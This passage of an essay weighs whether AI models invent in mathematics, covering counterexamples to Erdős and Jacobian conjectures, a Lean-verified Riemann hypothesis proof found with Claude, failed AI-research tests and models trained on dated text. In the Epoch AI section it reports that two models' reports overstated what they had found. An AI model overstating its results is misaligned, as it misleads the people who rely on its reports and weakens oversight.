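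Sawin explains why people were unlikely to try that. If a mathematician replaces the Gaussian integers with any single larger system and then adds primes as Erdős did, the number of pairs grows at the same rate. Testing larger systems one by one therefore doesn't show that size matters. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, had looked for a counterexample using systems of limited size and didn't find one. He had thought of letting the size grow, but such attempts are hard to think through and often fail.

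Experts differ on how original the model's achievement was. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematical work, says in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model invented nothing fundamentally new and "just executed like an amazing mathematician." The number theorist Arul Shankar credits it with "original ingenious ideas."

To make such judgments more exact, Timothy Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. If the hints take k bits and the reconstruction takes time t, the difficulty is roughly 2^k + t, since an expert without hints could try all 2^k possibilities. The first hint here would be to look for a counterexample. That is nominally one bit, but Gowers would count a surprising hint as more. For an expert who gave Erdős a 95% chance of being right, this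 one would count as −log₂ 0.05, or about 4.3 bits. A later hint would be to try number systems of increasing size while keeping the primes bounded.

Gowers guesses that the full series of hints is fairly short, and that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof of a related Erdős conjecture would need a longer one. He says he is speculating, but the approach separates the familiarity of the ingredients from the difficulty of finding the right combination, which the word "recombination" does not. Familiar ingredients make the hints easier to follow, while a large number of possible combinations makes the right one harder to find.

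In Boden's terms, the proof mostly combines known ideas, and the model reached it by exploring a route that people had dismissed. That is enough to contradict Wolf's remark about unrelated facts. It also counts against Felin and Holweg, because most experts believed Erdős, and the texts a model learns from reflect what experts believe. According to a column for the Mathematical Association of America, the model's willingness to assume that Erdős was wrong was one of the two crucial things it brought to the problem. Shankar says that most of the model's recorded reasoning was an attempt to build a counterexample. The model could attempt this without being sure that Erdős was wrong.

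Prevailing opinion can still limit models' progress. Barreto and Price found that GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told it a problem was unsolved, so they learned to present the problem as easier than it was.

People played a small but important part in the proof. OpenAI's researchers chose the problem from Erdős's list and asked whether he had been right. The model produced the proof in a single attempt, and people used another OpenAI program, Codex, to improve the presentation. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and made it shorter and more general, although they saw only an edited version of the model's reasoning. One of them, Melanie Matchett Wood, believes the same group would have found a counterexample if they had spent as long looking for one, but that nobody would have had a reason to bring them together. She also warns that looking at one success leaves out all the times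 a model has claimed a proof and been wrong.

Four mathematicians have already used techniques related to this idea to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, about how quickly the sums and products of a set of numbers must grow.

### From counterexamples to proofs

The next famous problem to be resolved was the Jacobian conjecture. It concerns polynomial maps, which use polynomials to move each point of a space to a new point. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches volume near a point. If it is never zero, the map can be undone near every point, but not necessarily everywhere at once. For example, the exponential function e^z can be undone near every point, but not everywhere at once, because it sends both 0 and 2πi to 1. The conjecture was that a polynomial map can always be undone everywhere at once if its determinant is a non-zero constant.

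On 20 July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a polynomial map in three variables that is a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked the result with a computer in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. They report that Alpöge credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work leading to the map. It isn't clear from this how closely Alpöge directed the search.

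Anyone with the right software can verify the map in moments, but Terence Tao considers it very unlikely that brute force would have found it (*A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, What's new, 2026). Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, in *Jacobian Conjecture*, later found simple properties that explain which products of variables appear in the map, but could not explain the numbers that multiply them. In Boden's terms, finding the map looks like exploring, since the rules for what would count as a counterexample were fixed in advance.

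*Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026) describes asking Claude, within days of the discovery, what mathematicians had believed before it. Claude replied that nobody had found a counterexample and that the problem was still open. A model can be unaware of events after its training data ends and still be able to work out things that the data doesn't contain.

Gowers had been relieved that the May result was a counterexample, because he could imagine a model finding one by trying many things and getting lucky. A proof that Erdős was right would probably have needed a major new idea. In October, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns puzzles made of many rules. Each rule links two unknowns, so the value of one fixes the value of the other. The conjecture was that it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles in which nearly all the rules can hold at once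 from puzzles in which hardly any can. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would also give fast solutions to a huge class of other problems that seem to have none.

The proof has consequences for many practical problems, such as dividing a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. A method from the 1990s always achieves at least 87.8% of the maximum, and guaranteeing any more is now known to be NP-hard. In the blog post *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, thinks the proof invents a completely new construction. This is one expert's remark, not a detailed comparison with earlier work, but she was well placed to know what people had tried. Her view makes it harder to explain all of the year's results as known tools applied to new problems.

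### The Riemann hypothesis

The most famous result came on 20 November, when Alpöge released a full proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, implies that prime numbers are distributed about as regularly as they could be. An equivalent statement is that the number of primes up to x differs from a standard estimate by no more than a constant times √x log x. In August, Anthropic had reported that Claude failed to prove the hypothesis but found a smaller related result while trying.

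Alpöge writes that he and Claude had been combining two quite different ideas in a simplified setting, and that he guided the work to the corresponding setting for the real problem. Then, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." He describes the proof as a descendant of Sergei Stepanov's argument for a similar but easier problem. Stepanov's argument uses a property called multiplicity, which has no obvious counterpart for whole numbers. Claude suggested imitating it with a chain of about √X steps for a sum over the numbers up to X. Alpöge expected the length of this chain to astonish other mathematicians.

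This was a collaboration, unlike the unit distance proof. Alpöge had hoped to work on the problem since he was a student, and he chose the direction. But he says he is not an expert in some of the mathematics the proof relies on, so Claude must have contributed more than routine calculation. Nobody has yet analysed the argument closely enough to judge how much of it recombines older ideas.

Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. Volunteers had confirmed four things:

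- Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, the standard library of mathematics for Lean.
- Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem at the end of the proof is exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several separate checkers, written in different programming languages, had accepted the proof.

Two of the checkers come with a proof that, assuming standard set theory, they can't accept an invalid proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, records that all 175,187 parts of the code passed. Mathematicians can therefore be sure that the hypothesis is true, although none can yet explain its whole proof.

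### Does a proof count if nobody understands it?

De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, think this misses the purpose of a proof, which should be something mathematicians can share, follow and learn from. Following a proof lets them see why a theorem is true without relying on anyone's word. If they only learn that several programs accepted 17 million lines of code, they have to trust the programs.

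This is a good reason to want more than a certificate, but the result still has value. Mathematicians have proved many theorems that assume the Riemann hypothesis, and those theorems no longer depend on an unproved assumption. The objection is also about what people get from the proof, whereas Felin and Holweg argued that a model could not produce such a proof at all.

How well people understand a proof also changes with time. Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) confirms a shorter version of 76,000 lines, which appeared five days after the first. That is still about five times the length of the unit distance proof in *Beyond the Library* (2026), which took 14,831 lines with two older theorems taken as given. The mathematicians who studied the unit distance proof reduced the argument to a few pages.

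Even a short proof may not teach people much. Thomas Bloom, another of the nine, gives "a moderated yes" to the question of whether the unit distance result improved our understanding of geometry. The result shows that number theory is more useful in geometry than people suspected, but it introduced no powerful new geometric tools. Wouter van Doorn, who works on Erdős's problems in his spare time, told Quanta that AI systems are now clearly better at mathematics than he is. He still rewrites their proofs because his versions are simpler, more general and easier to read.

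### Who asks the questions?

People posed all of these problems. Daniel Litt, who helped check the unit distance proof, notes that AI's best independent work in mathematics has come from going through lists of existing problems and solving some of them. A human mathematician usually picks a few questions out of curiosity and tries to understand them deeply.

Less than a week after news of the Riemann proof, a colleague made a stronger version of this objection to the mathematician Olle Häggström, saying that AI can't be creative because no AI has ever come up with a question as important as the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström (2026), in *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, replies that AI has hardly had time to meet this standard. A question takes years to become famous, and he estimates that models have been able to do research-level mathematics on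 their own for less than a year.

That answers the colleague but not Wolf, who wanted questions that open up new research rather than famous ones. There is little evidence on whether AI can ask such questions, beyond Chandra and colleagues' impression that agents lack taste in problems. Gowers guesses that AI will soon be good at asking interesting questions and building theories. Researchers could find out within a few years by counting how often mathematicians choose to work on questions that models have posed.

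Wolf's standard is also far above expert level. He estimates that the breakthroughs he has in mind happen once or twice a year in all of science, so nearly every working scientist would fail to meet it.

### Where models have failed to invent

Results outside mathematics are less impressive. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a method for training AI, then compared their methods with a recent human one the models had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement. Claude Fable 5, the model that helped find the Jacobian counterexample, achieved 2%. Both models' reports overstated what they had found.

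Two newer models that already knew about the human method did better but still did not fully solve the task. Missing the idea therefore can't fully explain the failures; turning a good idea into a working method also takes skill.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions whose answers had not been published. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who did the original work rejected both results.

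Part of the contrast with mathematics comes from how people select the problems. In May 2026 a team at Google DeepMind reported that its best agent had solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, for a few hundred dollars each. An agent with this success rate would fail more than 97% of the time on a single problem chosen in advance. Epoch AI chose its problems in advance, as did Kirgis and colleagues, who had only two. The famous proofs are successes that developers announced, and outsiders rarely learn how many attempts failed.

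Checking is also harder in experimental work. A program can confirm or reject a proof with certainty, so a model can discard its mistakes and try again. But a training method may look better in one small experiment by luck and fail in a larger one. Each experiment costs money, and somebody has to judge whether the result is worth reporting. The models in Epoch AI's test apparently judged this badly.

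### Testing models on dated text

A model that solves an open problem may have learned most of the solution from recent papers. Training a model only on text from before a known discovery is one way to test what it can discover. Wolf proposed a similar test in 2025, using a recent discovery absent from the model's training data.

Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, has suggested a specific test, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026). A developer would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. Much of what Einstein needed already existed by 1911. He had published special relativity and the idea that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects, and mathematicians had worked out how to describe curved spaces. The test would therefore show whether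 a system can combine known ideas into a theory that changes the rules of physics.

The answer would also be easy to check. Astronomers knew in 1911 that Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's law could explain. In general relativity, the extra turn per orbit, in radians, is

6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²))

where G is Newton's constant, M is the Sun's mass, c is the speed of light, and a and e describe the orbit's size and shape. For Mercury this gives the missing 43 arcseconds.

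The question would be hard to ask without giving away the answer. A prompt that told the model to treat gravity as the curvature of space and time would supply the central idea. Gowers's measure would help, because the examiners could count how many hints a model needs.

Researchers have begun to build models of this kind, though none comes close to Einstein's level. In *Introducing talkie* (2026), Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text from before 1931. They showed it a few programs in Python, a programming language from 1991, and asked it to write others. It did far worse than a similar model trained on modern text, and succeeded only with very short programs or small changes to the examples. Given a program that encodes a message by shifting its letters, it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. This is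 a tiny discovery, but the model had to apply the idea of reversing an operation to a kind of text that did not exist when its sources were written.

The model's failures are weak evidence of a limit on learning from the past. It trained on about 260 billion tokens, many of them from imperfect scans of old books, while Meta used roughly sixty times as many for Llama 3. Its successes are also uncertain evidence, because some later text got through the filters and the model knew a few facts about the Second World War. In a test on general relativity, a single modern physics article in the training data could give the model the answer.
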